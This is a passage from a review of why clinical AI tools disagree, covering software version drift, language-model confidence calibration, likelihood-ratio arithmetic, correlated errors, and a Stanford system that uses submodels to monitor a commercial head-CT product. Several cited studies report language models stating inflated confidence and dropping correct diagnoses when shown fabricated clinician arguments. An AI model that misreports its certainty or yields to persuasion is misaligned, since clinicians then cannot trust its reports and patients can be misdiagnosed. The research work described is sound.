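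Even identical models can conflict if they receive different information. A warning score calculated before the morning blood results arrive may be lower than one calculated an hour later. Missing information makes doctors disagree too. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed physicians' judgments of chatbots' answers to health questions. The physicians had disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. This difference explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing details would probably have settled few of the disputes.

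### Software updates

An update can make a tool disagree with its own earlier version. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of a tuberculosis product on chest X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa. CAD4TB scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and a screening programme sends everyone above its chosen threshold for a sputum test. The table shows what would happen at a threshold of 40.

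| CAD4TB version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of people sent for a sputum test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 27.0% |
| 6 | 0.79 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 45.9% |
| 7 | 0.80 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 10.3% |

The three versions rank patients about equally well, but versions 6 and 7 must disagree about at least 35.6% of the people screened, mostly because the scoring scale changed between versions. To match a radiologist's sensitivity of about 81%, a screening programme would need a threshold of 40 with version 5, 47 with version 6 and 20 with version 7.

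*Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with another product. On the same X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, the median score rose from 0.35 in the older version to 0.61 in the newer one. When the researchers kept the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. When they raised the threshold for the newer version, the two performed about equally well.

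Both teams complain that makers do not explain what changed between versions. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* recommends evaluating each new version as a new product. Without that check, two clinics using different versions of the same software could give one patient opposite results, and neither would have reason to suspect the software.

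### Wording and chance in language models

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually picking each piece partly at random from the likely candidates. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same question. Rewording the question, or prompt, can also change the answer.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, tested how often three leading models changed their recommendations on 50 written clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. When the researchers reran the same text, the models changed their recommendation about 3% of the time. The figure stayed below 9% when the researchers reworded the text without changing its meaning, and rose to 23% when they reversed the ethical considerations.

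These effects are small, so chance or wording is probably not the main reason two chatbots disagree about such a dilemma. Open-ended diagnosis may be less stable because the model has to produce the possible answers as well as choose between them.

### Confidence scores on different scales

The tuberculosis products also show why equal scores can mean different things. Among people whom CAD4TB version 6 scored above 40, about 2% had confirmed tuberculosis, compared with about 6% for version 7. (Not everyone had a sputum test, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.) In both versions, a score of 40 out of 100 therefore meant far less than a 40% chance of the disease. Other products report scores from 0 to 1, according to the Malaysian Ministry of Health's *Computer-Aided Detection or Artificial Intelligence for Chest X-Ray*, which look even more like probabilities. A doctor may read 0.9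 from one product and 90 from another as the same level of certainty, although the makers never put them on a common scale.

Neural networks also tend to give scores that are too extreme. Training rewards a network for giving the correct label a score close to 1, so even after it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, it can still improve its result by pushing its scores closer to 0 or 1. Its scores on new patients may then be more extreme than its accuracy justifies.

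Many networks also have to divide a total probability of 100% among a fixed list of labels. If the patient's disease is not on the list, all of it goes to wrong labels, and one of them may get most of it. Two networks with different lists can therefore both give high scores to wrong and incompatible answers.

Some products provide a clue that a high score is unreliable. The medical-imaging company Harrison.ai explains in *Uncertainty and confidence in medical imaging AI* that a tool that combines several models can display the range of their scores alongside a single number. A wide range may mean the tool has not learned from enough similar cases, even if the score is high. The company adds that many vendors overlook this problem. A doctor who sees only "90%" from each of two tools can't tell whether the models inside either one agreed.

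### How language models express confidence

An image classifier calculates a score for each disease on its list. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and when a user asks how sure it is, it generates a number the same way it generates any other text. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* notes that such a model may present its answer confidently even when its underlying probabilities are very uncertain.

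The confidence a language model states can differ greatly from the probability it calculates for its answer. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 500 multiple-choice medical questions. In one experiment, they removed the correct answer from every question. Llama 3, a small model that anyone can download, then stated an average confidence of 97%, while the average probability it had calculated for its chosen option was 28%.

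Newer and larger models state confidence that better matches their accuracy. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,000 questions from the same collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. They grouped each model's answers by stated confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps. The average gap was 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5, 9.4 for Gemini 2.5 and 12.7 for the older GPT-4o.

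Accuracy predicted this ranking poorly. Gemini 2.5 answered more questions correctly than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%) but was more overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 4.1 points for questions about skin to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that each model may use the 0–100 confidence scale differently. If so, two chatbots that give conflicting answers, each with a confidence of 95, may not be equally sure.

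*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which uses general questions instead of medical ones, suggests that calibration is improving. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 12.4 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. But it was 34.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model that answered only 55% of the questions correctly. A doctor who uses a medical chatbot may not know whether it runs on a large model or a lighter one.

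The ranking can also depend on the measure. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* found an average gap of 25.1 points for Claude and 8.3 for Gemini on the same images of mouth disease. But Claude did slightly better on the Brier score, which measures how far each prediction is from the truth.

Average calibration may matter less to patients than how confident a model sounds when it makes its worst errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* tested older models on explaining radiology results and found that they presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence. The share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

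### When a case is ambiguous or unfamiliar

A useful confidence score should fall when a case is unclear. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, said in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that language models' scores often did not. Lange's team saw models report the same numeric confidence for a patient from a setting outside the models' training as for a textbook case. Lange gave no figures for this observation, but several experiments have tested similar situations.

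Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to their questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, falling from 90.9% to 89.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.9% to 79.8% for GPT-5. The researchers treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions were complete and the models answered them about as accurately as before, so a model was arguably right to ignore the warning.

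In a more worrying experiment, the researchers replaced each correct answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose it for 38.2% of the questions and GPT-5 for only 19.2%. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69.1%, but it still gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. The new option was not quite accurate, because the questions still contained enough information and only the correct answer was missing. That might explain why a model did not choose it, but not why the model was highly confident in a wrong answer.

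The same problem can occur with images. *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research* tested language models on breast tissue samples. With the input masked, accuracy fell to about 50%, close to guessing, but average confidence was still 67.6 out of 100. The models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

Other evidence is more favourable. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, wrote 45 short cases in which a patient had either Alzheimer-type dementia or memory problems caused by depression, and gave each to GPT-4.1 nano in three formats. The model's confidence fell when information was missing. When each correct answer was paired with each wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence in about 88% of pairs. Overall, the model was underconfident. It chose correctly in 93.5% of the cases that had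 a right answer, but its average confidence was 78.4%.

The tool did worst when moderate evidence for dementia came with some signs of depression. In those cases it was right 44% of the time, while its confidence averaged 73%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only nine answers, four of them correct. But two tools also seem most likely to disagree when the evidence is mixed, and the confidence score gave little warning of errors in these cases. Average confidence stayed between 64% and 85% in every type of case that Nazzal tested, a range so narrow that a doctor might not notice the difference.

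Chatbots may also hide uncertainty by leaving out other possible diagnoses. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) took 21 language models through 29 written cases step by step. The models were best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at the differential diagnosis, the early list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. They often failed more than 80% of the questions about that list, though the marking was strict, and a model failed a question if it left out one correct condition or included one wrong one. Rao and colleagues still conclude that the models settle too early on a single answer.

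Two tools that are similarly uncertain could appear to contradict each other if each shows only its most likely diagnosis. Suppose two chatbots both calculate nearly equal probabilities for pneumonia and a blood clot in the lung. One may name pneumonia and the other the clot. The doctor would then see two firm, opposite diagnoses, although the models' probabilities were almost the same.

### Models that stay consistent when physicians disagree

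A model often gives the same answer each time it is asked, even on questions that divide experts. Chandak and colleagues put their 50 dilemmas to 25 US physicians and 12 language models. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. When asked about each dilemma ten times, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of the dilemmas.

How much a model's answers varied was almost unrelated to how much the physicians disagreed. The correlation averaged −0.005, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across individual models.

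The study suggests that a doctor who asks a chatbot the same question twice and gets the same answer has learned little about whether other doctors would agree. It can't show that models are overconfident about diagnoses, because the researchers measured consistency and did not ask the models how confident they were. The dilemmas also required weighing values, such as a patient's freedom against their safety, and had no correct diagnosis.

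The models also differed from one another in which values they favoured, about as much as the physicians did. Two models can therefore make opposite recommendations, and each may repeat its own nearly every time. Their explanations usually gave reasons for both options, so a doctor who reads only the final recommendation could miss that the decision was close.

### Two calibrated tools can still contradict each other

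Suppose developers fixed all these confidence problems. In an invented example, two perfectly calibrated tools assess the same 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. Each tool gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%. Tool A gives 80% to 500 patients, of whom 400 are ill, and 20% to the other 500, of whom 100 are ill. Tool B's two groups have the same numbers of ill and healthy patients as Tool A's, but not all the same patients.

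If the tools' errors are independent among both the ill and the healthy, the patients fall into four groups. For example, A gives 80% to 400 of the 500 ill patients, and B gives 20% to a fifth of those 400, or 80 people.

| Tool A | Tool B | Ill | Healthy | Total | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 320 | 20 | 340 | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 80 | 80 | 160 | 50% |
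| 20% | 20% | 20 | 320 | 340 | 6% |

Of 1,000 patients, 160 get a risk of 80% from A and 20% from B, and half of these patients are ill. If B displays its result as "80% confident: no disease", the doctor sees two opposite answers with equal confidence. Another 160 patients get the reverse, so the tools contradict each other on 32% of all patients. They would conflict less often if they made more of their errors on the same patients.

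Both tools are correctly calibrated. A gives 500 patients an 80% risk of illness, and 400 of them are ill (320 + 80). Within that group, the risk is above 80% for patients whom B also rates as high-risk and below 80% for the rest. A's score can't reflect that difference, because A calculates it without B's result.

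## What does a split between two tools say about the patient?

In the last invented example, half of the 1,000 patients were ill, and so were half of the patients the tools disagreed about. The two results cancelled out because they were equally strong evidence in opposite directions. When one result is stronger evidence than the other, a split changes the patient's risk, and anyone who knows enough about the tools' errors can work out by how much.

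### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result points towards or away from a disease. *Likelihood ratios*, a tutorial that takes its examples from eye clinics, defines it as the probability of the result in a patient with the disease divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. For a tool that answers yes or no, the two ratios are:

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

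likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The final probability also depends on the starting probability, which doctors call the pre-test probability.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that they don't. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

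odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

### The chest X-ray, worked through

In the invented case of the 62-year-old smoker, Tool A reported a suspicious nodule and Tool B reported nothing suspicious. Suppose that 10% of such patients have lung cancer and that a report of a suspicious nodule counts as a positive result. Tool A has a sensitivity of 0.80, Tool B has a sensitivity of 0.60, and both have a specificity of 0.90.

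A's positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8 (0.80 ÷ 0.10), which turns odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) into odds of 8 to 9 (47%). B's negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.44 (0.40 ÷ 0.90), which lowers the probability to 28%. If B had also flagged the patient, its likelihood ratio of 6 would have raised the probability to 84%.

The patient's risk after this split is therefore nearly three times what it was before the X-ray. B misses four cancers in ten, so its negative result is only weak reassurance. In the opposite split, where B flags the patient and A doesn't, the probability of cancer is 13%, hardly higher than before the X-ray.

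These percentages apply only to patients whose risk before testing is 10%. In Sheffield, where 1.4% of patients had a visible lung cancer, the same split would mean a risk of about 5%, and two positive results would mean a risk of about 40%.

The calculation does not use the 90% that each tool displays. Even if both figures were calibrated probabilities, the two results would not be equally strong evidence. In a group where 10% have cancer, software that reported 90% confidence in "no cancer" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated without examining any X-rays. Its result would have a likelihood ratio of 1, while a calibrated report of 90% confidence in "cancer" in the same group would have a likelihood ratio of 81.

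### When the tools make the same mistakes

The calculation above, like the earlier example, assumes that the tools' errors are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones. That is a strong assumption when both tools read the same image, because both may miss a faint tumour or mistake a shadow for one.

Suppose instead that the tools' errors are correlated, so they tend to be wrong about the same patients. Each tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but compared with independent errors, the share of patients flagged by both tools rises from 48% to 55% among those with cancer and from 1% to 5% among those without it. The table compares the two assumptions for 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer.

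| Tool A | Tool B | Cancer / no cancer, independent errors | Risk of cancer | Cancer / no cancer, correlated errors | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 48 / 9 | 84% | 55 / 45 | 55% |
| Flags | Clears | 32 / 81 | 28% | 25 / 45 | 36% |
| Clears | Flags | 12 / 81 | 13% | 5 / 45 | 10% |
| Clears | Clears | 8 / 729 | 1% | 15 / 765 | 2% |

Agreement between the tools loses most of its value as evidence of illness. When the errors were independent, only 9 healthy people received two false alarms, but now 45 do, so a patient flagged by both tools is almost as likely to be healthy as ill. In the smoker's case, where only A raised a flag, the risk rises from 28% to 36% because fewer healthy people get a false alarm from A alone. When only B flags a patient, the risk is now exactly 10%, the same as before either tool ran.

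Correlation also changes what a hospital gains by adding a second tool. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests depend on each other in this way, the second is more sensitive among patients the first flagged and less sensitive among those it cleared. In the correlated example, B detects 69% of the cancers that A found but only 25% of those that A missed. A hospital that bought B to catch A's misses would therefore catch far fewer than its advertised sensitivity of 60% suggests.

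Sensitivity and specificity alone barely narrow down the patient's risk. With the figures for A and B, the risk when A flags and B clears could be anywhere from 18% to 100%, depending on how their errors overlap. The top of that range is unrealistic because the tools would have to raise false alarms on exactly the same people, but their separate accuracy figures don't rule it out.

### Why hospitals seldom know the overlap

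Researchers usually evaluate diagnostic tests one at a time. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that studying each test in isolation makes it hard to estimate how two tests behave together, and that the simplest approach is to assume they are independent. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* found that 16 of 22 British health technology assessments, the reports that help the National Health Service decide what to pay for, modelled a combination of tests. Most of these 16 either did not discuss dependence between the tests or assumed there was none, and only two checked whether the assumption mattered. The assessments date from 2015 or earlier and were not about AI, but a hospital that combines two AI tools faces the same lack of evidence about how they behave together.

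To measure the overlap, a hospital would have to run both tools on the same patients and then find out who was ill. For a rare disease, this takes many patients. The Sheffield team needed 5,235 X-rays to collect 72 visible cancers, and two tools might disagree about only a few dozen of those. A software update could then make the result obsolete. Hospitals often lack even the simpler comparison of two products' accuracy. Maiter and colleagues, quoted by AuntMinnie, warn that "a lack of information regarding comparative performance" could lead hospitals to choose inferior devices.

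### How often AI tools share errors

Assuming that two tools err independently is a poor default when the exact overlap in their errors is unknown. The networks that differed only in their random starting values shared about half of their errors on breast ultrasounds, and products from different companies can also fail on the same cases.

*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases chosen to be difficult. All seven failed the same 11. On average, two systems both passed or both failed 74.4% of the cases, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. That excess is modest, but in 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems also picked the same wrong option. None expressed doubt about a case that it went on to fail. *ClinEdge* concludes that "asking a second vendor is not really a second opinion", which is fair for difficult cases like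 these, but shared failures should be rarer among ordinary patients.

Two tools can agree on a wrong diagnosis, and better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 general-knowledge questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no link between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, comparing their answers may therefore become a less reliable way for a doctor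 to spot the errors that remain.

Tools make some of the same errors because of the image. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) collected close-up photographs of skin that several algorithms had misclassified and showed them to dermatologists. The dermatologists' agreement with the correct diagnosis was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.61 on a control set. They also agreed less with one another. Poor image quality and visual artefacts explained part of the difficulty. When two tools agree on a wrong answer for this reason, a doctor looking at the same picture is unlikely to notice the error.

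### Disagreement as a warning of error

If tools share only some of their errors, a disagreement between them can reveal the errors they don't share. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a language model's own confidence is little help when the model is confidently wrong, but that a second model may give the same answer a very low probability. That work used general tasks, but the most detailed clinical test comes from Stanford, where Fang, Johnston and colleagues built an "ensembled monitoring model" (*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, 2025).

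The researchers monitored a commercial product, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull. Its maker does not disclose how it works. The researchers trained five neural networks of their own, the submodels, to do the same job, using 18,370 scans from a public collection. They then ran the product and the submodels on 2,919 scans from Stanford and counted how many submodels agreed with the product on each scan.

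The researchers sorted the product's answers into three groups by how many of the five submodels agreed with it. If all five agreed, the case was labeled "increased confidence". A report of bleeding was labeled "decreased confidence" if two or fewer submodels agreed, but a report of no bleeding got that label only if none agreed. All other cases were labeled "similar confidence", meaning that the radiologist should trust the product about as much as usual. The researchers chose these limits with radiologists' advice, after seeing how accurate the product was at each level of agreement.

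The counts that Fang and colleagues published make it possible to calculate how often the product was right with and without full agreement.

| Product's answer | Submodels | Scans | Product was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | All five agreed | 653 | 97% |
| Bleeding | At least one disagreed | 190 | 79% |
| No bleeding | All five agreed | 964 | 88% |
| No bleeding | At least one disagreed | 1,112 | 63% |

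Overall, the product was right on 91% of scans when all five submodels agreed with it and on 65% when at least one did not. The product was therefore more likely to be wrong when a submodel disagreed, though it was still right more often than not. These percentages would be different in most hospitals, because 45% of the test scans showed bleeding.

Likelihood ratios make the result easier to apply elsewhere. When the product reported no bleeding, at least one submodel disagreed on 78% of the scans where the product had missed a bleed, but also on 45% of those where the product was right. Disagreement from at least one submodel therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. If 2% of the patients whom the product cleared had a bleed, such disagreement would raise a patient's risk to a little over 3%. Unanimous disagreement should be stronger evidence, and the researchers used their warning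 for negative results only when all the submodels disagreed with the product.

All five submodels agreed with the product on 138 of its 592 errors (23%). These were mostly very faint bleeds or things that look like blood on a scan, such as calcium deposits. The radiologist would have seen "increased confidence" on each of them, which Fang and colleagues warn could increase the risk of misdiagnosis. They could not find out whether the product's maker had used the same public scans for training, which would have made shared errors more likely.

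Warnings also waste time when the product was right. The researchers calculated how many of these false alarms there would be at three levels of prevalence, and compared them with the gain in accuracy if a radiologist reviewed every low-confidence case and always corrected the product's mistakes.

| Share of patients with bleeding | Product reports bleeding: gain / false alarms | Product reports no bleeding: gain / false alarms |
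|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

Each gain is relative to the product's starting accuracy, so the 38% looks impressive partly because that starting point is low. Judging by the product's error rates on the Stanford scans, fewer than half of its reports of bleeding would be correct at a prevalence of 5%. This fits with *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*, in which David Larson, one of the researchers, told Carey that the method is especially helpful against false positives. For negative results at the same prevalence, the false alarms outweighed the gain. Comparing the percentage gain in accuracy with the percentage of needless reviews is also a rough way to judge value, because a missed bleed can do far more harm than a second look at a healthy scan.

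Real radiologists would not correct every mistake, so these gains are all upper limits. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* reports that the method increased clinicians' confidence in more than half the cases, but that figure is the share of stored scans in the "increased confidence" group. The experiment did not measure how any clinician responded. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance varied with patients' gender, age and race, probably because the training scans included too few people from some groups.

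A hospital with two commercial tools has a cruder signal than the Stanford system. That system generally got better at detecting the product's errors as the researchers increased the number of submodels from one to four or five, and a second product adds only one result to compare. The hospital would also have to measure for itself how often the first tool is right when the two disagree.

### When agreement adds almost nothing

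In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, Siam, Faruk and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with two general chatbots. They gave 234 chest X-rays to GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked each model whether it saw any abnormality from a list. They proposed trusting the answer when the models agreed and sending the case to a human when the models disagreed.

The models agreed on 170 X-rays and were right on 132 of them (77.6%). They disagreed on the other 64, and Claude was right on 48 of those (75%). Claude was right on 76.9% of all the X-rays, so a doctor who already had its answer would have learned almost nothing from whether GPT-4 agreed. Both models also did worse than always answering "absent", which would have been right 83.8% of the time.

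GPT-4's likelihood ratios explain the result. It reported an abnormality on 39% of the X-rays that the study counted as abnormal and on 33% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for a positive answer and 0.9 for a negative one. Both ratios are close to 1, so GPT-4's agreement or disagreement with the other tool could change the estimated probability of an abnormality only a little.

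Siam and colleagues report much higher agreement, 91.3%, on 50 X-rays that came with clinical notes. However, they had no real notes, so they generated them from the correct labels, with a phrase stating whether each abnormality was present, which gave the models the answers. The counts are also inconsistent, since both models were supposedly right on 42 X-rays, yet Claude was right on only 38 in total. The figure is therefore not good evidence that agreement between chatbots makes a diagnosis trustworthy.

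How much a disagreement means can also depend on the finding. *CheXthought* (2026) compared three newer models with human readers on chest X-rays. Overall, two models disagreed about as often as two humans did (33.8% and 31.8%). For collapsed lung tissue, the models disagreed 52.9% of the time and the humans 30.8%, so the models often split where human readers would have agreed. For air around the lung, the models disagreed less often than the humans (20.9% and 37.6%), so agreement between two models doesn't mean that radiologists would find the image clear-cut.

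### When the second tool has seen the first answer

The calculations so far assume that each tool reaches its answer separately. This is true of two products that take the same X-ray straight from the hospital's archive. But a doctor can tell a chatbot what the first tool concluded, and the chatbot may then adopt that conclusion.

Nobody appears to have tested this with another diagnostic tool's answer, but two experiments in 2026 tested it with suggestions from clinicians. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models, with different settings for how long a model reasons before it answers, on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses from the case alone, and then again after seeing a clinician's list.

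When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. It reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, though some of that improvement probably came from copying the list.

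In the same study, a simulated clinician argued against the diagnosis a model had chosen. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis in 100% of cases when the model was wrong and the clinician was right, and in 97% when the model was right and the clinician argued for a plausible alternative. A switch therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which makes it useless as confirmation that the clinician is right. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering switched in 26–28% of cases when the clinician was right and in 6–7% when the clinician was wrong. Their agreement was better evidence that the clinician was right, but they also rejected most good corrections.

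A clinician's disagreement sways a model far more when it comes with reasons. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave models 308 medical exam questions and told them that a clinician disagreed with their answer. GPT-4o abandoned 1.2% of its correct answers for the suggested wrong one when given no reasons, and 31.2% when given a plausible but fabricated explanation. It also corrected 93.5% of its errors when given a sound explanation, compared with 19.6% without one.

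The researchers had GPT-4o write the fabricated explanations, and the prompts presented them as a clinician's view. Text generated by a language model can therefore lead a language model to drop a correct answer, at least when the text is attributed to a clinician. Something similar could happen when a doctor pastes one chatbot's reasoning into another and asks whether it is right. Groups of AI agents that discuss a case may reach a false consensus in the same way.

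The second model's confidence may not reveal whether its answer is right. In one test, Zhu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases. Its average confidence was then 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get a model's own list of diagnoses before sharing theirs, especially if the model readily changes its answer to match the user's. Telling the model "I am not confident in my reasoning" also restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried it on. The same precautions make sense when the first opinion comes from a tool, but clinicians can easily bypass them by accident. If the smoker's doctor tells a chatbot that the X-ray shows a suspicious nodule, the doctor is presenting Tool A's conclusion as a fact about the patient.

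## What does conflicting AI advice do to a clinician's decisions?

No trial appears to have given clinicians two diagnostic tools that contradict each other. In the closest experiments, clinicians saw one system that offered several treatments, a model's prediction that contradicted a clinical trial, or a diagnosis that did not seem to fit the same system's map of the eye. Conflicting advice changed many of their decisions, sometimes for the worse. Little is known about whether it would also make them delay or order more tests, because clinicians in these experiments were asked to answer immediately.

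### Several treatments from one system

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat this with fluids and with drugs called vasopressors, and they often disagree about the right mix. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI advice affected this choice among 228 critical care physicians in the United States. For each patient, the AI system found the 100 most similar patients in its records and compared how many had died after each treatment.

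The researchers wrote six difficult cases based on real patients, and each physician judged four to six of them. One group of physicians saw the single treatment with the lowest death rate. Another saw two or three treatments with low death rates, and a third saw one to three treatments to avoid. Every physician also judged one case without advice.

Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment for each patient. A decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

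| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | – |

The only statistically significant difference between the groups was that physicians did better with one recommendation than with a list of treatments to avoid (p = 0.002). In the analysis planned in advance, which used the experts' full ratings, this difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). No form of advice differed significantly from no advice. The gap between one recommendation and several options could be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't show that several options made decisions worse.

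The system gave poor advice on these cases, as the last column shows. Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than the advice, partly because they adjusted it. When the recommendation was poor, 38.8% of their decisions were one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different choice of vasopressor, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians' decisions. Physicians who saw several options moved towards the listed treatments by a similar amount whether the advice was good or poor. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation left physicians more attention for the patient, which is plausible, but they did not measure attention.

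Some physicians disliked seeing several options. "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence," one wrote. Six of the 158 physicians who left comments made this kind of complaint, and five of those six were in the group that saw several options.

A doctor with two conflicting diagnostic tools might well feel the same, but these physicians were using one system, which offered treatment options. The experts gave the top rating to as many as four treatments for the same patient, so two different recommendations could both be good, whereas two tools that answer "bleeding" and "no bleeding" for the same scan can't both be right.

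### Two sources that point in different directions

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a direct contradiction in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They asked 32 physicians, 29 of them still in training, to choose between a "red" and a "blue" treatment for a man with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians first saw the results of a clinical trial, which always favoured red, and then a machine-learning model's prediction for this particular patient. The researchers had made up both the trial results and the prediction.

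When the model agreed with the trial, all 32 physicians chose red. When the model showed no survival benefit from red, 21 of them (66%) switched to blue. When it also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 (88%) switched. The patient would have qualified for the trial in both conflicts, so the physicians had no obvious reason to set the trial's results aside. Their average confidence fell in both conflicts, but neither fall remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

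Most of the physicians who switched did so before they knew anything about the model's quality. In another case, where the patient fitted neither the trial nor the model's training data, 23 physicians switched to blue after seeing the prediction, and only 3 changed their choice again when they learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients.

Hussain and colleagues see this as a sign of over-reliance, or following AI advice when it is wrong. That is hard to establish here because the data were fictional and neither treatment was the correct answer. The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the prediction "Patient Level", which could make the prediction seem more relevant. Still, the result is a warning for hospitals that expect doctors to trust established evidence over AI whenever the two conflict.

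An older experiment comes closest to testing a conflict over a diagnosis. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The AI system in the study reads retinal scans in two steps. One algorithm colours the parts of the scan that look abnormal, and a second uses this coloured map to suggest a diagnosis. The map and the diagnosis can seem to conflict because the first algorithm marks even tiny traces of disease, while the second may treat them as harmless.

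Each optometrist judged ten cases without AI, ten with the suggested diagnosis, and ten with both the diagnosis and the map. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the system was wrong or gave high probabilities to more than one diagnosis. The optometrists matched the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the suggested diagnosis, and 68% when they also had the map. They still reported trusting the system more when they saw the map.

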